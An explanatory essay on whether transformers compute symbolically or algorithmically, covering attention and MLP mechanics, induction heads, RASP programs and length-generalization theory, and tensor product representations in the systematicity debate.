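# Do transformers compute symbolically or algorithmically?

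## What happens in one forward pass, and what "symbolic" and "algorithmic" mean

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence, usually text, and computes on all its elements in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now use it.

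Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a transformer does. It consists of matrix multiplications and a few simple functions, and anyone who has the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could in principle work through it on paper. Language models can write working software and prove theorems, and people have traditionally explained such abilities by rules and symbols, but nobody wrote rules or symbols into these networks. Researchers still disagree about whether training has produced algorithms, symbol manipulation, or only a very large number of rough rules whose combined effect is usually right. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "symbolic" and "algorithmic" mean.

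### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything. The model then exchanges each number for a vector called the token's embedding, a long list of numbers set during training. In the 2017 model the embedding had 512 entries, and in large models it can have tens of thousands. The original design also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the attention step described below does not account for order by itself.

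A forward pass is one run of the input through all layers of the model, and it yields the probabilities for one next token. Each token position has its own vector, which starts as the embedding, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. A single component uses only a small part of the vector's dimensions, so many components can pass different information through the same vector without interfering with one another.

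Each layer makes two additions. If x stands for the vectors in the residual stream, then

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. (Models also rescale the vectors around these steps, which can be ignored here.) GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 such layers.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token position to another. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position. The dot product is a single number, large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that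 sum to 1, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues reads

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

Softmax turns the scaled scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 1 at three positions become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head's output is then almost a copy of the first position's value, and researchers say that the head "attends" to that position. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity and their weights to zero, so that each position draws only on itself and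 earlier ones. A last learned matrix brings the result back to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream. Much of what heads can do depends on a separation that Elhage and colleagues stress, in which queries and keys determine where information comes from and separate matrices determine which information the head copies.

The second half of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which Vaswani and colleagues call a feed-forward network. It treats each position on its own:

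MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, the matrix W₁ expands the vector from 512 to 2,048 numbers, the maximum sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ reduces the result to 512 numbers. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers is the activation of one neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relays the view that a neuron's column in W₁ detects a pattern, and its row in W₂ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present. On this view, an MLP resembles a long list of if-then rules applied at the same time. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and Elhage and colleagues found them far harder to interpret than attention heads.

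After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The software around the model picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass on the longer text. Each pass adds one token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

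A comment on the LessWrong post *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* points out that a result from an early layer at one position is available to all later layers at later positions, without going through the text. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model emits it as a token and reads it back in. Depth, the number of computing steps that must follow one another, is therefore limited within one pass, mainly by the number of layers. A chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers, gets around this limit by adding passes. Complexity theorists have worked out what this limit rules out.

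### An induction head, step by step

The best-known example of a describable mechanism inside a transformer comes from models too small for most practical uses. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs, then worked out from the weights what the models were doing.

The one-layer models were close to lookup tables. Each head had learned which next tokens become more likely given the current token and one earlier token. A head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at". The tables were crude, because a single head computes which earlier token to attend to separately from how that token affects the output. A head that favours both of these phrases must therefore also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type.

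Two-layer models had a better mechanism, which the researchers named the induction head. It continues repeated patterns. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. If we treat each name as one token, the computation runs as follows.

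1. A head in an earlier layer attends, at every position, to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Sally" now holds two pieces of information: the token here is "Sally", and the token before it was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. The keys come from the part of each vector that records the previous token. The query for "Aunt" therefore matches the key at "Sally".
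3. The later head copies the identity of the token it has found, "Sally", into the residual stream at the second "Aunt", in a form that raises the logit of "Sally" as the next token.

The head in steps 2 and 3 is the induction head proper, but it can't work without the earlier head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why a single layer is not enough. At the start, B and the second A share no information, so no query at the second A could pick out B.

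Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for induction heads by feeding models a sequence of completely random tokens and then repeating it. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, statistics from the training text can't help a head pass. Heads that pass apply the same rule whatever the tokens are, which is why Elhage and colleagues compared the two-layer models to a computer program running an algorithm.

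It is less clear how much of a large model's ability depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads produce most in-context learning, the capacity to predict later text better by using earlier text. They studied 34 transformers and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. They found strong causal evidence in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Later work provides some of the missing causal evidence. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, blocking only the characteristic attention pattern in a small share of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival candidate,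 "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. So induction heads exist and matter in larger models, but they may not be the main source of in-context learning there.

### Three tools, and a word with two meanings

Claims about what happens inside a network usually rest on one of three methods. Probing means training a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. Ferrando and colleagues caution that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Ablation means switching a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring what gets worse. The results can mislead because a zeroed activation may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

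Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. Ferrando and colleagues describe a model that completes "Paris is in" with "France" and "Rome is in" with "Italy". If copying one MLP output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the answer to "France", that output carried information that helps determine the country. Ablation and patching are both causal interventions, in which the experimenter changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers disagree about how many such checks are needed before a description counts as true of a network.

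Researchers who use these tools often call a set of heads and neurons a "circuit" if together they carry out one behaviour. The induction head and its helper in the earlier layer are a standard example. In complexity theory, "circuit" means a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops that serves as a mathematical model of computation. Both senses come up constantly in debates about transformers. From here on, "circuit" means only a Boolean circuit, and "subnetwork" means a set of model parts that carries out one behaviour.

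### Three ways to add 36 and 47

Three quite different devices could correctly add all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99.

The simplest is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with their outputs. The device finds the entry for 36 + 47 and returns 83. Each problem needs its own entry, so the entry for 36 + 47 doesn't help with 36 + 48 or 136 + 47. The extreme case is the "Blockhead", a hypothetical system that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which imitates intelligent behaviour using an enormous memorized table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the most dismissive accounts of language models in effect treat them as approximations of a Blockhead. A model cannot literally be a lookup table for text in general, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, far more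 than any model could store. A table for two-digit addition is feasible, though.

Another device might use heuristics, which are rules that cover only some inputs, or are only roughly right, and have to be combined with others. One rule could be that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 7 gives a number ending in 3. Another could be that a number in the thirties plus a number in the forties gives a number from 70 to 88. Together they leave two candidates, 73 and 83. A third rule, that anything from 35 to 39 plus anything from 45 to 49 makes at least 80, eliminates 73. In a transformer, each rule would raise the logits of all the answers compatible with it, and the logit of 83 would rise the most. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that several language models do arithmetic in roughly this way, with neurons that respond, for example, when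 one of the numbers falls within a certain range. It calls the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

The method children learn at school is to add 6 and 7 to get 13, write down 3 and carry 1, then add 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8. This is an algorithm, a single procedure with defined intermediate steps that gives the right output for every input of a given kind. It works for numbers of any length and requires memorizing only the sums of single digits. An algorithm can therefore contain a small lookup table, and each of its steps may look like a modest rule on its own. It is still an algorithm because the steps are arranged so that the result of one is used in the next. Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, describe the combination of heuristics they found as unordered.

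If the three devices all score 100% on two-digit sums, a two-digit test cannot distinguish them. Testing longer numbers might, and so might searching the model's activations for the carried 1. The pattern of errors can also help. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A reliable counting procedure would do about as well on both. Errors like these can suggest that a model is not running an algorithm, though this result covers one model and one task, and current models are far more capable.

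### Algorithmic is one thing, symbolic another

The carry method also has symbolic structure, which means that discrete elements are placed in positions, any element can fill any position, and operations depend on the positions. Here the elements are the ten digits and the positions are the columns, and what a digit contributes depends on its column. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) calls the element a "filler" and the position a "role". In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object.

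Vectors do not automatically have such structure. If a network represented a sentence by adding up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical representations, because a sum does not depend on order. The same is true of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. To distinguish them, the network needs some form of variable binding, which links each value to its variable or position so that later steps can look the value up or replace it. A transformer's input and output text are both symbolic, since each is a sequence of discrete tokens in numbered positions, but whether the vectors in between also have symbolic structure is an open question.

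Showing that a network follows an algorithm does not show that it manipulates symbols, though people often treat the two as the same. For example, to find what time it is five hours after nine on a clock face, you can turn the hour hand to 270 degrees and then 150 degrees further. The total, 420 degrees, is the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. This procedure is an algorithm because it has definite steps and works for every pair of hours. But it uses no digits or columns, only an angle that varies continuously, and nothing in it resembles an element filling a slot. A system can also have symbols without an algorithm. A table of 10,000 memorized sums consists entirely of digits in positions but contains no procedure for adding.

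Induction heads are harder to classify. They follow a procedure, and after the first step the vector at "Sally" records "Aunt" in the role of previous token, a role any other token could fill. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes what these heads do as "largely content-independent" copying. By the definition above, that is a small piece of symbolic structure, though a single fixed role is much simpler than the nested expressions of logic or grammar.

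### Levels of description

A distinction the neuroscientist David Marr made in 1982 helps clarify what the parties disagree about. Marr held that any system that processes information needs to be explained at three levels: the task it performs and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. His example was a cash register. Its task is addition, because the rules shoppers expect a bill to obey are the rules of addition. For instance, the order of the items should not change the total. The algorithm may be the carry method, and the implementation may be gearwheels or transistors. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm with a very different implementation. Ku and colleagues apply these levels to language models, where the implementation is the network's units and weights.

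Griffiths and colleagues use it to argue that a symbolic description can be right at one level and wrong at the next. A network trained on logic, grammar or computer code approximates a symbolic system, so that system correctly describes its task, but this doesn't show that the network applies symbolic rules internally. Cognitive scientists used to infer symbols in the human mind from behaviour, such as producing and understanding new sentences. Neural networks now behave in the same way, so Griffiths and colleagues conclude that support for symbols at the level of the algorithm must come from other evidence, including a better understanding of how the networks work inside. Confusing the levels can also make people disagree when their accounts may be compatible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the argument over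 how small networks do clock arithmetic to this confusion, because it found that accounts that conflict in their details share one more abstract solution.

The dispute about transformers is mostly about Marr's middle level, and there are three views. The first is that a transformer runs short programs, in which its layers carry out a sequence of definite operations that a person could write as code, much as the induction head does. The second is that training leads networks to build symbolic structures out of vectors, with fillers bound to roles, even though nobody designed them to. The third is that most of what looks like a procedure from outside is many shallow heuristics, applied in parallel and added up.

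## The view that transformers run short programs

Computer scientists often describe recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time, as finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states as symbols arrive. Transformers had no such counterpart until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer's layers. RASP has turned the loose idea that transformers run programs into the testable claim that if a short RASP program solves a task for inputs of every length, a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to get long ones right too.

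### Writing a program in layers

A RASP program turns its input into an output sequence of the same length. It starts from the tokens and their positions, and it has two ways to make new sequences from existing ones.

An elementwise operation changes each entry without using the others, for example by marking every "a" with 1 and all other letters with 0. In a transformer, the MLPs perform these operations.

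RASP moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate. Select takes a key and a query from every position, applies a yes-or-no test to each key-query pair, and records the results in a table, which corresponds to a head's attention scores. For each position, aggregate then averages a sequence's values over the entries that passed the test, much as a head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. This is a simplification, because RASP gives all selected positions equal weight and ignores the rest, whereas softmax can produce any mix of weights.

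Weiss and colleagues give a program for the share of "a" in a string. With one more line it decides whether "a" or "b" is in the majority:

```
is_a   = 1 if tokens == "a" else 0
all    = select(1, 1, ==)
share  = aggregate(all, is_a)
output = "a" if share > 1/2 else "b"
```

For the string "aabab", the first line gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The second compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so all 25 entries of the table are true. The third averages the five indicators and gets 3/5 at every position. Since 3/5 is more than a half, the output is "a".

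One transformer layer can do this. One dimension of each token's embedding can hold the indicator. A head whose scores are all equal gives each of the five positions a weight of 1/5, so it outputs 3/5, and the MLP compares this with 1/2. In a model that generates text, the mask hides later positions, so the head's outputs at the five positions become 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5, but the last position still has the right answer. Neither the program nor the weights depend on there being five tokens.

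RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its programs can therefore look odd to a programmer. To sort a list of different numbers, a RASP program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and uses that count to move it straight to its final position, instead of swapping neighbours until the list is in order. For 30, 10, 20 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which puts 10 first, 20 second and 30 third. The second step needs the result of the first, so the program takes two attention layers.

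Tracing these dependencies through a program gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for the task. Weiss and colleagues checked this on eight tasks by training four transformers of the predicted size on each. The best of the four exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks. When they removed a layer, average accuracy at reversing a string fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. But models with a single layer still averaged 99.0% at sorting. They seem to have counted how often each symbol occurred, which works well with a small alphabet but isn't the program's method.

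### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues could derive the shape of a transformer from a program, but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a nearly standard transformer. Tracr first works out which variables depend on which and what values each can take. It then builds an MLP for each elementwise step and a head for each select-aggregate pair, and assigns them to layers so that each variable is computed before those that depend on it. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. For example, a program that computes the share of x's so far becomes a model with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions encode the input, one marks the x's and one holds the running share.

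Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, added loops with a language that compiles to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing an output. One ALTA program computes parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. It passes a running answer one position to the right in each layer, so a string of N symbols takes N − 1 layers. Another program adds two numbers in N + 2 layers, where N is the number of digits in the longer one. In their tests, the compiled model made no errors on sums of up to 50 digits.

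A compiled model proves that some setting of the weights runs the program, but not that training would ever arrive at that setting, because a person chose the program and a compiler produced the weights. An experiment by Lindner and colleagues suggests that training can easily change how a model computes its results with little effect on the results themselves. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, to compress a compiled sorting model's residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalizing departures from the original layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean a match. The compiled model had one dimension for each possible target position, and the compressed one had apparently switched to encoding the position as a single number.

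### Why training might favour short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used RASP to make a claim about learning. They start from the fact that a fixed set of transformer weights defines a function on inputs of any length (leaving aside how the model encodes positions). If training on short inputs produces a procedure that doesn't depend on length, the model will also answer correctly on longer inputs without further training. This ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization, and it is a common test of whether a model has learned an algorithm.

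They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to inputs longer than those it was trained on if a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, a short RASP-L program expresses that solution, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. RASP-L is a dialect of RASP that leaves out operations a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. For example, a RASP program can divide a position's number by two, but a RASP-L program can only compare positions and step to the next or previous one, because a position code that supports division over 20 positions has no natural extension to 50.

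Zhou and colleagues argue that program length matters in training because procedures that are simple for a transformer to represent are also easy for it to learn. They propose, as a "toy model", that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This is a version of the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of the data is the most compact one, but with compactness measured in operations natural to a transformer.

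They illustrate it with a network that had to output 1 only when all 20 bits of its input were 1. During training the last five bits were always 1, so the network could have ignored them, and a rival theory of simplicity, based on the degree of polynomials, predicts that it would. The trained transformer got every test case right, including those whose only 0 was among the last five bits. In RASP-L the full rule is one line that looks for a 0 anywhere, and a rule that skips five positions is more complicated.

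The conjecture relied on RASP-L, which lacked a complete formal definition. Researchers could show that a task had a short program by writing one, but they couldn't prove that a task had none. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with an extended version of C-RASP, a dialect built on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values. A program for majority simply counts the a's and b's, three and two in "aabab", and checks which number is larger. The extended version can also look a fixed distance back and use position patterns that repeat at regular intervals.

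Huang and colleagues then proved a theorem about an idealized learner. For each input length n, the learner considers transformers that are right on every input up to length n/2 and picks one with close to the lowest complexity. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the attention that depends only on how far apart two positions are. If the task has a C-RASP program, then beyond some value of n the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n. The proof uses the fact that the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Every wrong candidate makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain.

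The same framework explains some failures. Suppose a model must check whether the second half of a string repeats the first, with N symbols in each half. Huang and colleagues proved that in their class of transformers, computations on the second half can use only about C log N bits of information from the first, where C is a constant for the model, because attention heads can pass on little more than aggregate counts. An arbitrary string of N bits takes N bits to describe, which exceeds C log N for large enough N, whatever the value of C. There is therefore no C-RASP program for copying arbitrary strings or adding n-digit numbers.

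This is the best formal reason to expect training to favour short programs, but it assumes idealized training. Real training uses a sample of inputs, follows gradient descent with no guarantee of finding the simplest solution, and has no explicit penalty of this sort. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual weight initialization has a similar effect to part of the penalty. They cannot yet say how long the training inputs have to be.

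### Expressible does not mean learned

One objection is that the theorems and compilers above show what transformers could do, while a trained network may have learned something else entirely.

The parity program in ALTA is an example. Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. Some had shared weights and, in principle, enough layers to learn the step-by-step program. All of them handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more 1s than any in training. A network would be expected to fail this way if it added up the 1s and had learned, for each total it had seen, whether that total was even. When the researchers instead compiled the attention weights and trained the MLPs on the intermediate values of a step-by-step program, the network generalized. So the MLPs could learn their part of the program,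 but training on inputs and answers alone did not produce it.

This result also complicates the idea that training prefers simple programs. In ALTA, the version of the step-by-step program that covers the training data has 7 rules and the summing version has 31, yet the trained models behaved like the summing version. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training may instead prefer programs that need the fewest layers. Whether a program counts as short depends on the language it is written in, and nobody has shown which language gives the right measure.

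We also can't tell from a transformer's correct answers which program it is running. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. They compiled each program and made 100 variants of it. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

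Zhou and colleagues anticipated the objection. They call their conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it concerns behaviour. They make the falsifiable claim that the existence of a short program predicts which tasks a transformer will generalize on, but they do not claim that a trained model's weights resemble those of a compiled one.

### How well the predictions have held

Zhou and colleagues first tested seven tasks. They could write short RASP-L programs for four: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on all four. For example, those trained to count in sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at 150. Transformers failed to generalize on the other three tasks, which were addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated symbols. On addition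 and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training.

The study's more convincing evidence is that changing the format of a task changed the results. For parity, they labelled each position with a letter and had the model keep a running tally in a chain of thought, which reduces the problem to one simple step per token. Once training covered strings of up to 40 symbols, every model was perfect at 50. For finding the most frequent symbol, they added a chain of thought that looks natural to a person but has no short RASP-L program, and performance got worse, contrary to the common expectation that intermediate steps always help.

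Still, this study called a task "hard" if the researchers had failed to find a short program for it, which leaves some room for judgement. Huang and colleagues removed much of that room by proving that some tasks have no such program. They took 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize, found C-RASP programs for 13, and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if the model was right at every step. The models generalized to the longer strings on the 13 languages with programs but failed on the other four. The results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory.

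One of the four languages is very simple. A string of a's, b's and e's belongs to it if the last letter other than e is a b. The language models a flip-flop, a memory switch that a and b set and e leaves unchanged. Recurrent networks handle it easily, so the difficulty lies with transformers, not the task. *Born a Transformer* makes a related point about the theory's precision.

*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that all of Zhou and colleagues' tasks are within the known limits on what one forward pass can compute, so those limits alone cannot separate the successes from the failures, but C-RASP does. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) adds that the failures extend to languages that contain parity or the flip-flop as a hidden sub-problem.

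Until recently, each prediction required someone to find a program or prove that none existed. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. It can distinguish languages that seem similar. For example, transformers generalize very differently on strings made from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" than on strings made from "ab" and "aabb". Across a broad set of regular languages, the procedure predicted length generalization better than any earlier classification.

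This record is strong evidence that the existence of a short counting program is related to what transformers learn. It is also evidence against explaining the successes purely by heuristics, since rules fitted to strings of 50 symbols would have no obvious reason to be right at every step of strings three times as long. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes its answers, for the reason Sun and Toneva's six programs illustrate. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support by extracting short programs from many of the small transformers that generalize.

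Nearly all these tests used small transformers trained from scratch on a single task, without a chain of thought. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, extended the theory to models that write out intermediate steps. A chain of thought lets a transformer express the hardest step-by-step problems, but they proved that, with a fixed vocabulary, it does not extend the guarantee of length generalization to those problems. One obstacle is looking up the latest value of something that has changed several times, much as in the flip-flop. To address this, they label positions with unique marker tokens and record each change of value, so that the model can recover the current value by counting. In their experiments, this improved length generalization in small models. The same ideas improved the answers of three pretrained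 language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which suggests that larger models share some of these constraints, though better answers to a reformatted prompt do not show that a model is running a program.

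## The view that transformers build symbolic structures out of vectors

RASP describes the steps a transformer might take, but not how its vectors represent a structured input, such as a sentence, between those steps. The view that they represent it as fillers bound to roles comes from a debate about neural networks that began almost thirty years before the transformer.

### The 1988 challenge

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists proposed small neural networks as models of the mind. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that such networks could not explain how people think. Their main evidence was what they called systematicity, meaning that the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have certain others. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands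 "the girl loves John". If people learned English by memorizing a phrase book, they could easily learn one sentence without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called a model "Classical" if its complex representations consist of parts and its operations depend on how those parts are arranged. A Classical machine can infer A from A&B using a rule that applies to every expression of the form P&Q, however long P and Q are, so it can also infer C from C&D. They contrasted this with a network in which one node stands for A&B and excites another node that stands for A. The first node doesn't contain the second, even though its label contains the letter A, so the network could have this connection and lack the corresponding one for C&D.

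One possible solution is to give the network a separate feature for each word in each role, such as "John-subject". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that "John-subject" and "John-object" would have nothing in common except their labels, so it would be a mystery why anyone who can use one can also use the other. These features also couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both sentences would activate exactly the same ones. More specific features, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would avoid the confusion, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences.

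Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a symbol system, much as the transistors in a computer do. They argued that the theory of the mind would then still be about symbols, and that the network would only explain how the brain implements them. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to a "language of thought" if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

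In reply, Chater and Oaksford pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Other connectionists offered specific models as answers, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these models met the challenge.

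### Three answers

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on how neural networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists hold that the success of networks allows us to drop symbols from theories of cognition. They think symbolic rules roughly describe behaviour but do not correspond to the processes that produce it. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by running one internally. Limitivists take a position between these two, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1988. They hold that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realize them only approximately.

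Suppose we could edit the internal state of a language model that has just read "cats chase dogs", replacing "cats" with "wolves" as the subject. If implementationalists are right, this should work perfectly for any noun. Limitivists would expect it to work nearly always, with some errors that depend on the words. Eliminativists would not expect to find a subject role that all nouns share, because how the model handles "cats" as a subject may have little to do with how it handles "wolves".

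### How a vector can hold a structure

To defend anything but eliminativism, one needs an account of how a list of numbers could contain symbols in roles. Smolensky published an influential one in 1990, the tensor product representation. It gives every filler a vector f and every role a vector r, and represents the whole structure as

Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a matrix. The representation of the structure is the sum of the matrices for all its filler-role pairs.

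Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let the fillers be A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3) both for "A then B" and for "B then A". Now let the role "first" be (1, 0) and the role "second" be (0, 1):

```
A then B  =  A ⊗ first + B ⊗ second

   [ 1  0 ]     [ 0  3 ]     [ 1  3 ]
   [ 2  0 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]  =  [ 2  1 ]

B then A  =  B ⊗ first + A ⊗ second

   [ 3  0 ]     [ 0  1 ]     [ 3  1 ]
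   [ 1  0 ]  +  [ 0  2 ]  =  [ 1  2 ]
```

The two orders now have different representations. To find out which item came first, we multiply the matrix by the vector for "first", a step called unbinding. For "A then B" this gives (1, 2), which is A, and for "B then A" it gives (3, 1), which is B.

With these roles the matrix is just the two fillers side by side, but that is a special case. If "first" is (0.6, 0.8) and "second" is (0.8, −0.6), then "A then B" becomes

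```
   [ 3  −1 ]
   [ 2   1 ]
```

The vector for A no longer appears in the matrix, but multiplying the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) still recovers it, because 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. So a vector can have symbolic structure that nobody could see by looking at the numbers.

Multiplying by the role vector works exactly here because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A similar linear step gives exact recovery whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions allow only two such roles, so exact recovery from structures with more roles requires role vectors with more dimensions. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is no longer exact, but it can still be accurate in practice.

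A transformer's residual stream holds vectors of a fixed length, not matrices. McCoy and colleagues therefore use the formula W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum into a vector of the right length.

Tensor product representations answer both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections to role features. "John" has the same filler vector as subject and as object, so a network that can represent "John loves the girl" already has the vectors it needs to represent "the girl loves John". Roles can also have structure, so the subject role in one clause can differ from the subject role in the next, and the network can represent that John loves and Bill hates without confusing the two. Tensor product representations also need far fewer vectors. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, a separate feature for each word in each role would require a million vectors, whereas a tensor product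 representation requires 50,020.

It is less clear that this makes a network a symbol system by Fodor and Pylyshyn's own standard. They required that a complex symbol literally contain its parts and that those parts cause the system's behaviour. In the last matrix above, A's contribution is spread over all four numbers and mixed with B's. Recovering A is a kind of probing, so it doesn't show that the network uses A. A better test is to change only A's contribution and see whether the network behaves as if its input had contained something else in first position.

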